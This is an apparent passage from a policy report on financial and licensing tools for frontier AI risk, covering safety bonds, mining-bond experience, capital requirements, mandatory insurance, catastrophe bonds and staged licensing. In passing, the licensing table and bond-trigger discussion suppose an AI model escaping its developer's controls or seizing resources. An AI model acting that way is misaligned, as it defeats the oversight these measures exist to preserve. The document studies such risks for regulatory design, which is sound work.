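Sharing also makes the bond more affordable by reducing the size needed. If forfeiture is certain, the leader's threshold becomes (I + B) / [(1 − 2s)π]. A $0.1 trillion bond and a one-sixth share then have the same combined effect as a $0.2 trillion bond alone or a one-third share alone.

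Making the winner pay would be difficult. Tan assumes that the first to build safe AGI will dominate its rival militarily and economically, which would also make it easier to break its promise to share. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that under an escrow agreement between states, a country with powerful AI might be able to steal its deposit back, or could keep its promises until the custodian had returned the money and then break them. The deposits that are politically possible may also be small compared with the benefits of the technology. Bonds are therefore more promising for companies under a government strong enough to keep their money than for governments racing each other.

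### Experience with environmental and mining bonds

Cornwell and Costanza tested an environmental bond with a computer game. Each player ran a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, the company paid for environmental damage after it occurred, and the amount varied at random to represent uncertain enforcement. Between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond. Players were supposed to maximize profits, though the instructions also suggested that they might want to limit environmental damage. In the preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond.

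This is weak evidence for AI policy. Players always faced the bond second, after at least 20 simulated years of practice. They also could not lobby the regulator, dispute the rules or move their company abroad.

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991; published in *Ecological Economics* in 1993) compares environmental bonds with bonds that workers post against shirking, and identifies three limits: moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions. An employer who can keep a worker's bond has a reason to accuse the worker of shirking. A regulator that keeps forfeited bonds could face the same temptation, which is an argument for having someone else decide when a bond is forfeited.

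The most practical experience with such bonds comes from American coal mining. Since 1977, federal law has required mine operators to restore the land they disturb and to provide a financial guarantee in case they do not. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that regulators held about $10.2 billion in these guarantees in 2017. Surety companies backed 76% of this amount, and 12% was collateral such as cash and letters of credit. The remaining 12% was self-bonds, which are backed only by the operator's promise to pay from its own funds.

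Mine operators forfeited more than 450 financial guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cost of restoring the land in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough in the rest. Shortfalls occurred when operators departed from the mining plan on which the regulator had based the amount, or when mining caused unexpected water pollution. Regulators can ask for more money then, but the operator may no longer be able to pay.

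Self-bonds failed more predictably. Three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. GAO cites an official estimate that the three held about $2 billion in self-bonds. Insurance Journal (2016) put the figure at $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counted $2.4 billion held by bankrupt coal companies, out of $3.86 billion nationwide.

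Coal companies' promises to pay for mine cleanup, known as self-bonds, lost most of their value when regulators needed them. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Coal Mine Companies Should Cover Full Cleanup* (2016) reported that Wyoming accepted deals that set aside $75 million for more than $450 million of Arch's self-bonded costs and $61 million for $411 million of Alpha's.

Wyoming ordered the operator to replace its $411 million self-bond in 2015, but the operator went bankrupt without complying. The state let the company keep mining without a valid guarantee because it thought the company was more likely to pay for restoration if the mine stayed open. According to GAO, the operator replaced the bond about 17 months after the order. By late 2017, all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, so taxpayers may have avoided the worst losses. GAO still advised Congress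 to abolish self-bonding, and noted in February 2026 that Congress had not done so.

Surety companies can fail too, though the examples in GAO's report are small. Alabama had collected $127,000 of $760,000 in bonds from one insolvent surety, and Alaska had collected none of a $150,000 bond.

Despite these failures, the economist James Boyd, who reviewed American rules on financial guarantees, concluded that they significantly improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement. The coal record fits this conclusion, since forfeited bonds paid for the whole restoration more than twice as often as they were known to fall short. But regulators can estimate the cost of refilling and replanting a mine and can see whether the operator has done it, and they would have neither advantage with an AI catastrophe. The mining evidence therefore supports bonds tied to specific, observable duties much more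 than bonds meant to pay for a disaster.

A self-bond, a developer's promise to pay from its own balance sheet, would be worth least after a disaster that had destroyed the company's value. A regulator might also hesitate to take billions of dollars from a developer if the government or the wider economy depended on it, much as Wyoming hesitated to close a mine.

### Tied-up capital and disputed triggers

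A bond costs money even if the developer never breaks a rule. If investors expect a return of 12% a year and the escrow account earns 4%, a $10 billion bond costs $0.8 billion a year. An established company might manage this, but a start-up with $1 billion could not post the bond. The requirement could then protect the largest developers from competition. A regulator could reduce this problem by tying the bond to the model's capabilities, so that small companies with weaker models would post less.

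A surety company could also post the guarantee for a fee. State mining regulators told GAO that sureties prefer short, well-defined obligations, so they would probably be more willing to guarantee that a developer will follow a certification rule than that its AI will never cause a catastrophe. They might still demand collateral from a start-up, which would bring back the original difficulty.

Stricter guarantees do not always produce a net gain. Insley's *Environmental bonds and public liability for resource extraction site cleanup* models a natural gas well and presents a plausible case in which requiring strict surety does not increase the well's total value to the company and the government. The government gains protection against cleanup costs but may lose tax and royalty revenue. For frontier AI, the comparable loss would include useful products delayed or never released, and the protection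 would have to be worth more than that loss.

Disputes over what triggers forfeiture could weaken even a large bond. A rule against uncertified release has to specify whether "release" includes giving access to fifty business partners, letting the developer's own staff use the model, or offering a modified version of a certified model. Mistaken forfeitures can also weaken the bond. If a developer that obeys the rule still has a 5% chance of losing its $10 billion bond, compliance costs it $0.5 billion in expectation, and the additional expected loss from breaking the rule falls from $9 billion to $8.5 billion. Fear of mistaken forfeiture would also make the money for the bond harder to raise.

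A developer gains less by delaying a dispute over a bond than by delaying a lawsuit for damages, because the bond money stays in escrow until the dispute is settled. But even a quick and accurate decision won't deter a violation that is worth too much to the developer. With a 90% chance of detection, a $10 billion bond deters only violations worth less than $9 billion. If an early release is worth $20 billion, the bond has to exceed $22 billion, or the regulator needs the power to stop the release.

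## Capital requirements, mandatory insurance and catastrophe bonds

A capital requirement makes the developer hold enough money at all times to absorb a large loss. Unlike with a safety bond, the money stays with the developer. The main purpose of the requirement is to raise b, the developer's private share of the loss.

In the worked example, a firm with $50 billion in assets could cause a $500 billion loss, so its b was 10%. A rule that made its shareholders put in another $150 billion would raise b to 40%, just enough for the firm to take the $2 billion precaution. The extra capital would also cost $12 billion a year, at the 8% annual rate used in the bond example, and the firm would drop any risky project that earned less than the cost of the capital it required.

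A smaller requirement can work if it falls when the risk falls. Suppose the regulator requires $100 billion from a firm with a 2% chance of catastrophe and $50 billion from a firm with a 1% chance. A precaution that cuts a firm's risk from 2% to 1% then saves it $4 billion a year, because it has to raise $50 billion less. But the regulator has to be able to tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk.

### The bank formula

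Bank regulators calculate capital as

capital = exposure × risk weight × minimum ratio

A bank that lends $10 billion to risky borrowers, with a risk weight of 150% and a minimum capital ratio of 8%, needs $10 billion × 1.5 × 0.08 = $1.2 billion of capital. Shareholders' money must fund at least that much of the lending, so shareholders absorb the first losses and depositors are safer. With a risk weight of 50%, the bank would need only $0.4 billion.

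Neither the exposure nor the risk weight has an obvious equivalent for an AI developer. A bank cannot lose more than $10 billion on a $10 billion loan, and regulators can base risk weights on long records of defaults. Nothing on a developer's balance sheet shows how much harm its models could do. If the regulator treated the $500 billion loss as the exposure and kept the risk weight and the 8% ratio, the developer would need $60 billion, or 12% of the loss. That ratio makes sense for a bank with thousands of loans that rarely fail together, but a catastrophe would cause the whole loss at once.

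The regulator could use a measurable proxy for the exposure, such as the computing power used in training or the number of users, and base the risk weight on tests of the model's capabilities and safeguards. The risk weight matters because a capital requirement based only on computing power would not fall if the developer made its model safer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, gives a similar example from the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for indemnity, a promise to cover their liability. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could reduce its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

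The rule would also have to specify what counts as capital. A developer's shareholders may have invested $60 billion, but if the company has spent it on chips and salaries, little may remain to compensate victims after a disaster. The developer would need to hold safe assets such as government bonds. The requirement would also have to cover the parent company, or a large firm could train its models in a subsidiary that owned almost nothing.

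Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose financial guarantees for commercial AI systems that exceed a set level of autonomy. The guarantees would be proportional to the scale of use and the potential harm, and could take the form of mandatory liability insurance or risk-weighted capital. They argue that companies check their AI systems' work too little when others bear the harm from mistakes. A company that pays for 10% of the harm will spend another dollar on checking only if that dollar prevents at least $10 of harm.

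Catalini and colleagues give no formula or risk weights. They concede that private capital may be unable to insure against the systemic effects of AI systems close to AGI. Even for lesser risks, they think insurers will be unable to set a price without standard incident reports and auditable records of what AI systems did.

### Insurance in place of capital

A developer that does not want to hold $20 billion in safe assets can pay an insurer to hold capital instead. How insurance affects the developer's behaviour depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the firm with $50 billion buys $20 billion of cover. If it causes a $20 billion loss, the insurer pays for everything, so the firm has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, which economists call moral hazard. If it causes a $500 billion loss, the insurer pays $20 billion and the firm still loses all of its own $50 billion.

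For the larger loss, insurance therefore adds to the money at stake without reducing the firm's share. But the precaution costs $2 billion and would save the firm only $0.5 billion and the insurer $0.2 billion in expectation, so even together they have too little at stake to pay for it.

Insurers can also influence how firms behave. They can inspect firms, charge riskier customers more, refuse to cover firms without certain safeguards, decline to pay when a firm has been reckless, and fund safety research. In the 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout examines when this influence outweighs moral hazard, and argues that it is most likely to reduce harm when firms had poor incentives before they bought insurance.

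Trout thinks this describes frontier AI, where developers race for market share and each leaves safety research to the others. The developer most willing to race ahead may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. He sees more to gain from insuring against catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product than from insuring against ordinary product faults, because customers already punish companies for those faults.

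Insurers often fail to realize this potential. Competition for customers may lead them to charge too little, and an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a cheaper rival. Insurers can also gain more from spending on lawyers than on safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cyber insurers that brought in lawyers after an attack to stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might be evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from a claim but left the company less able to prevent the next attack.

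A single insurer for the whole industry would not risk losing customers to a rival. But Trout points out that under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping everyone's standards low. He therefore prefers combining insurance with strict liability.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), stands to gain from such insurance, although he finished the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it.

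### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Trout compares two possible laws.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small product faults | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | No exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
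| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Independent insurers with high financial ratings |

Trout expects the first law to achieve very little. Insurers would continue to exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would insure themselves through pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive is not independent of its parent and has no reason to challenge it.

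The second law would require insurance that nobody currently sells. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual price of 6–10% of the maximum payout. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers did not.

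At an annual premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A developer that halved its risk might save $100 million of that, far too little to pay for the $2 billion precaution. The benefit of insurance would therefore have to come mostly from the insurer's inspections and conditions. Since a developer without cover could not legally operate, the insurer would have nearly the power of a licensing authority. Trout accepts that this could discourage the government from building its own expertise, but replies that private and public regulation can support each other, as when car insurers lobbied for mandatory airbags.

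Compulsory insurance could also protect the largest companies from competition. By Trout's figures, the Canadian developer Cohere had annual revenue of about $100 million in mid-2025, half the premium. Trout would apply the law only to companies at the frontier and could let the required cover rise with a company's activity. He would also ban captives, so that the largest companies had to join the same pool as everyone else. These measures would help, but a start-up would still face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

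### The nuclear precedent

Trout takes the insurance system for American nuclear power as a model. In the 1950s, electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act requires operators to carry insurance but limits their liability for an accident.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), an operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors covered by the system contribute up to $158 million per reactor, no matter whose reactor failed. These contributions add up to $15.0 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion.

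A possible 5% surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion, consistent with the "more than $16 billion" given in *Nuclear Insurance*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to the act. Operators owe nothing beyond this limit. If damages exceed it, *Senate Report 109-99* explains, Congress must review the accident and take whatever action is needed to compensate the public.

The statute, as published by OpenJurist, requires operators that contribute to the second layer to carry as much primary cover as private insurers will sell. The American Nuclear Society notes that this requirement rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. Neither layer's size is based on an estimate of the worst possible accident. Operators pay the second layer in annual instalments after an accident rather than setting it aside in advance, so victims depend on the operators' ability to keep paying.

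The insurers seem to have taken the risk seriously. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and it charges more for those with poor ratings. Trout cites evidence that these ratings correlate with the regulator's findings. He also describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that the insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation per reactor. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

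This is the best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster, but it is more about the chance of an accident than its cost. The insurers can lose at most $500 million per site, and the pool's maximum cover has not grown substantially in real terms since 1957.

Trout also credits insurers with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. It is hard to know how large a part, because a federal regulator and an industry body also oversaw the plants. The industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected them and was powerful enough to get a utility's chief executive dismissed.

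Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, treats the nuclear liability system as a template for AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a cap set by law.

Trout responds to the concern that a liability cap invites recklessness by arguing that a firm's assets already cap its liability, so a higher cap backed by insurance is an improvement. He doubts that liability far above $200 billion would make developers more careful and expects it only to reduce their activity. That is a guess, and reducing the activity may be the right result if it is dangerous enough.

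### Pricing a risk without loss data

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, among others, doubt that insurers will price AI risk in a way that rewards safety. Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Trout answers that every new risk starts without data, and that testers can cheaply attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size and the uses of its models would rise with the developer's activity.

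Cyber insurance partly supports this reply. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of what they collected in premiums. But policy limits and exclusions protected them from the worst losses. Trout also concedes that good results across a market do not show that insurers can tell a careful company from a careless one.

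Insurers have done much worse with disasters they had not imagined. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew the cover or raised its price. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as before. If the same happened after an AI disaster, developers could be unable to buy the insurance the law required.

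AI also changes faster than most insured risks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so loss records soon go out of date. They still think policies worth billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Many of the contributors would benefit from such a market, since they include employees of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

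Most AI risk currently falls under older policies that neither mention nor price it, and insurers have begun to exclude it. Catastrophes are even less likely to be covered, because existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A law could forbid such exclusions, as in Trout's narrow mandate.

But Trout and colleagues themselves suggest that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Three such companies account for more than 80% of deployments, so a failure at one could cause losses across many deployments at once. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest relying instead on a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government support.

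### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors to take on the risk of a particular disaster. Insurers use these bonds mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a commentary by Reti and Weil in AI Frontiers, proposes a version for frontier AI.

The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. Every year, the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined AI disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. If no disaster happens before the bond ends, they get their money back.

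A catastrophe bond is very different from a forfeitable deposit, although Tan treats the two as alternatives in a model of the AI race. The bond's investors lose the money, while the developer has paid only the coupons. The bond would therefore not impose the cost B that the leader must bear in Tan's model.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, which makes the coupon 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

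To encourage safety, part of the coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. The sums are too small to have much effect alone. A developer paying $10 million a year cannot save more than $10 million a year by improving its score. Even if the market grew to $5 billion and the coupon was 14%, each of the five developers would pay only $140 million a year. The index might matter more if regulators or customers also used it.

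Choosing a trigger for a catastrophe bond involves a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. A court judgment establishes who was responsible but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not coincide with real harm. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about blame but weakens each developer's incentive to prevent harm. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two triggers by moving the money into escrow when the event occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

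Another option is to let each developer define its own trigger and rely on investors to reject bad definitions. Investors might well demand a higher return for a vague trigger, because they could not tell when they would lose their money. But they would accept a lower return for a narrow trigger, because a bond that almost never pays victims is a safer investment. Developers would therefore have a financial incentive to cover as little as possible.

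Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign the risk was higher than regulators had assumed. A lack of buyers could also mean that investors distrusted the trigger, or did not want an investment that would lose money just as their technology shares were falling.

### How much of the loss these arrangements cover

All of these sums are small compared with the $500 billion loss in the worked example.

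| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| First AI catastrophe bonds | $0.35–0.5 billion | About 0.1% |
| Minimum cover under Trout's narrow mandate | $2 billion | 0.4% |
| Both layers of Price-Anderson | About $16 billion | 3% |
| Trout's estimate of the most that insurers could cover | $20 billion | 4% |
| The firm's own assets | $50 billion | 10% |
| Stake at which the firm takes the precaution | $200 billion | 40% |

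Trout responds that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the chance of larger ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. Reti and Weil make a similar claim for their bonds. This is plausible for a safeguard such as better security, which protects against both a costly theft and a disastrous one. It is less convincing for an AI system that causes no smaller incidents before a catastrophe.

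Developers could raise much more money by covering one another's unpaid damages, as Friedman proposes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue. The US agency that insures bank deposits sets banks' contributions in a similar way.

Suppose five developers have $50 billion each, so that together they could pay $250 billion, half the loss. The firm considering the precaution still has only $50 billion at stake, so taking it saves the firm only $0.5 billion. But each of the other four now saves $0.5 billion as well, so the precaution is worth $2.5 billion to the group, more than its $2 billion cost. The others would have a reason to watch the firm and help pay for the precaution.

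Friedman hopes that this shared exposure would lead developers to exchange safety tools and perhaps to form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. Trout also favours a mutual and notes that American insurers are exempt from much of federal antitrust law unless they organize a boycott. Rivals may still be reluctant to reveal how they train their models. They may also agree too easily on low standards, since they all want to release products quickly.

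Because the companies share the loss, one catastrophe in this example would bankrupt all five, including the most careful. Price-Anderson avoids this by limiting each reactor's contribution, but that limit is also why its fund is so small. If Friedman's formula counted only computing power and revenue, a developer could not reduce its share by becoming safer.

### Government indemnity and losses nobody can collect

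No insurance can pay anyone after human extinction, so Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks proposes charging developers beforehand. The government would agree to cover developers' liability for AI disasters, and every developer that trained a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to pay a fee based on the risk. Trout acknowledges that the government could not pay after an extinction either. For that risk, the fee is a tax, and it works because developers pay it in advance.

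The government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it is. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and they earn more for answers that are more common than predicted. In theory, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Developers would gain by understating their own risk, so the government could leave out a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

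Honest experts can still be wrong, and they disagree widely. In the 2023 survey that Friedman cites, one expert in ten put the chance of an extinction-level event at 25% or more. A fee based on 25% would be five times as high as one based on the median answer. The government would also have to put a price on extinction, and any figure would be hard to defend.

Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, through a matching scheme that favours projects with many supporters. Under the standard formula, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions, squares the sum, and tops up the project's funding to that amount. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million in total, whereas a project with $4 million from a single developer would receive no extra money. The scheme could add to safety knowledge even if the fees did not make developers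 more cautious. It would also reward developers for secretly funding one another's projects, so it would need rules against collusion.

Because developers would pay for each training run, the fee would mainly discourage step hazard. A developer that kept a dangerous model in use for three years would pay no more than one that withdrew it after a month. To charge for state hazard as well, the government would need to add a monthly fee for as long as the model remained in use.

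## Licensing in stages as capability grows

Bonds, capital requirements and fees make a dangerous step expensive, but a developer with enough money can still take it. A staged licence prohibits the step until a regulator approves it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) set out an early version of this idea. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, including risk assessments before deployment and outside scrutiny, and considered licences as one way to enforce them.

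### From application to revocation

Neither American federal law nor the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to hold such a licence. A complete scheme would probably have four gates.

| Gate | Evidence from the developer | When the regulator says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned computing power, expected capabilities, security measures, tests of the previous model | The safeguards are adequate for the most capable model the run could plausibly produce |
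| Internal use | Tests of the new model's dangerous capabilities and of the controls on it | The model is unlikely to escape those controls or help an employee do serious harm |
| Limited release | Records of internal use, and outsiders' attempts to defeat the safeguards | Vetted customers could do only limited harm, and the developer can cut them off quickly |
| General release | Incidents during limited release, and a plan for monitoring | The hazard stays below the limit for as long as the public can use the model |

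The developer would apply for a license before it starts training. Its application would contain a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The developer would have to persuade the regulator, so the regulator would refuse the license if the evidence were inconclusive.

Nobody knows exactly what a training run will produce, so the first permission should cover only part of the run. The licence could allow training up to a set amount of computing power, or until a test finds a listed capability, and then require a new safety case. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs continue.

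Internal use needs its own permission because a developer's staff, and the AI agents working for them, use a new model before any customer does. A limited release then lets the developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. Guerreiro and colleagues model this arrangement as a sandbox. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, should require a separate decision because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

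The regulator could revoke a licence if the developer broke a condition or if an incident undermined the safety case. An expiry date would also help, because the developer would have to show at renewal that the model is still safe, rather than the regulator having to prove that it has become dangerous. Revocation works best for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, though the developer still has to guard the model or delete it afterwards.

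### What a refusal changes

A licence mainly affects step hazard, because refusing permission to train works like a pause in development. State hazard from the current model continues during the delay, and safety knowledge grows only if someone uses the time for safety research.

Suppose training the next model carries a 2% hazard, the regulator will accept 0.5%, and the current model has a state hazard of 0.1% a month. The developer needs enough new safety knowledge to halve the training hazard twice. At the rates in Gan's scenario, this takes about 16 months with 5% of its computing power on safety research, or about 6 months with all of it.

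| What the developer does | State hazard while waiting | Hazard from training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains at once | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Waits 16 months, with 5% of computing power on safety | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Waits 6 months, with all computing power on safety | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Waits 16 months, learns nothing, then trains anyway | 1.6% | 2% | 3.6% |

A regulator that kept to its rule would never approve the last case. But it might give in after 16 months of complaints, and its refusal would then have nearly doubled the danger. It could guard against this by making safety research a condition of the licence. Compliance would be difficult to check, because safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable.

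### What drugs and reactors have in common with models

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the common comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

A drug company tests a molecule on animals and then applies to test it on people. Phase I trials check for toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug. It can demand further trials afterwards, change the label or take the drug off the market.

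Testing and the regulator's veto over new drugs strengthen each other. The regulator usually wants more evidence than a drug company would collect for itself, so the company tests more. The company also tries to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its newest drugs earn the most and it will soon need approval for the next one. Frontier AI developers probably have the same motive, since a model loses much of its value once a better one appears.

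But Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. A developer can retrain an approved model or connect it to new tools, and other companies build products on top of it, whereas a molecule stays the same after approval. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They have standard measurements of harms such as liver damage and trials large enough to estimate how often those harms occur, but no trial can estimate the frequency of an AI catastrophe.

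It is also difficult to develop and sell a drug in secret. The company has to register the molecule before it starts human trials, the trials involve hospitals and statisticians, and insurers generally will not pay for an unapproved product. But an AI developer can train and test a model entirely in-house. Drug-style licensing fits frontier AI better in one respect, because there are few enough companies for a regulator to watch them all.

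The more important difference is that a frontier model may be dangerous as soon as it exists. A drug regulator can wait until a company wants to give a new molecule to people, because the molecule harms nobody while it sits in a flask. Nuclear licensing is a closer comparison, because American regulators have traditionally required a company to get a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating licence before running it.

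Even this comparison is imperfect. A finished reactor sits idle without an operating licence, whereas an AI company's staff can start using a finished model within minutes. Both industries also face a political problem. The company has spent billions by the time of the later decision, so refusing permission looks much more wasteful than it would have at the start.

### A cap on danger together with a cap on delay

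At each of these stages, a regulator needs to know how much danger to accept and how long it may refuse a license. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise limits on both. The AI Futures Project has proposed that no frontier company should incur more than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. It also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so a regulator cannot delay development indefinitely.

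Gan's ceiling is a combined hazard of 4.9% a month for three companies, or about 1.6% each. The deadline allows each capability milestone to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. Full-speed development takes 18 months in this scenario, so development must finish within 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to reduce it by that factor, which takes 5.8 halvings. At 2.9 months per halving with all computing power on safety, the work takes at least 17.2 months. That fits within 30 months, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. The lowest productivity that could possibly work, as a fraction of the assumed value, is

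ln(57) / (0.236 × 30) ≈ 0.57

where 0.236 is the most safety knowledge a month can add. If the regulator cannot rule out a productivity below 0.57, no rule can guarantee both promises. And nobody has measured it.

This is a generous minimum, since it leaves no computing power for developing the model. Gan therefore tests a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, and capability does not grow. The developer then follows its original development path exactly a year late.

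The policy relies on computing power continuing to grow during the wait. By the end of the year the developer has four times as much, so it can repeat the original research with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research, leaving none for customers until development ends in month 30.

This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The requirement exceeds 0.57 mainly because advancing to the final model adds as much hazard as operating it. The total hazard without safety knowledge is therefore about 114 times the ceiling, and the developer must halve it one more time. Gan does not know whether any policy works if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

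At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the 75% assumes a productivity of 1, at which learn-then-replay would leave only 2%. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all the value in the first two years, but most of the five-year total comes from the much better services available at the end.

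If the regulator could be confident that productivity is at least 1, it could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and 39% of computing power for customers afterwards. That would reduce five-year services by 4.1%, a smaller loss, and again leave a risk of 8%.

These figures are assumptions or results derived from them, not estimates of what would happen. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgments of 75% and 18 months as inputs. The 57 follows from those judgments and from assumptions about how danger grows with capability, and the 8% and 13% are the model's resulting outputs. Gan reports that the required productivities stay the same if full-speed development carries a risk of only 25%, 10% or 5%, but this is because the ceiling falls along with the danger. Under a fixed ceiling, a less dangerous technology would need fewer halvings.

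The scenario also shows that a licence with a monthly hazard ceiling can still allow a high total risk. A developer that stayed at exactly 4.9% a month for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe. A regulator could instead limit the total hazard over the whole period.

The other lesson is to refuse early. At full speed the hazard first exceeds the ceiling in month 13, and no later refusal can undo that violation. Under Gan's main assumptions, a one-year pause spent partly on safety research also helps most at the beginning, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting until month 9 is better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless. Even then, waiting lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

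### Who can stop a model today

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need approval before releasing a model, and the Commission has much less power over a model that an American company uses only internally.

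The US government has already cut off access to AI models without a licensing law. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day. A government can therefore act quickly against a frontier developer, but Congress did not design export controls to judge the safety of AI models, and they don't set a series of tests for developers to pass.

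Several proposals would create a more specific power.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In committee since July 2026; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain serious incidents | In committee since July 2026 |
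| Senate draft | The government, possibly through the courts | Still under negotiation in September 2026 | Draft |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Private draft |

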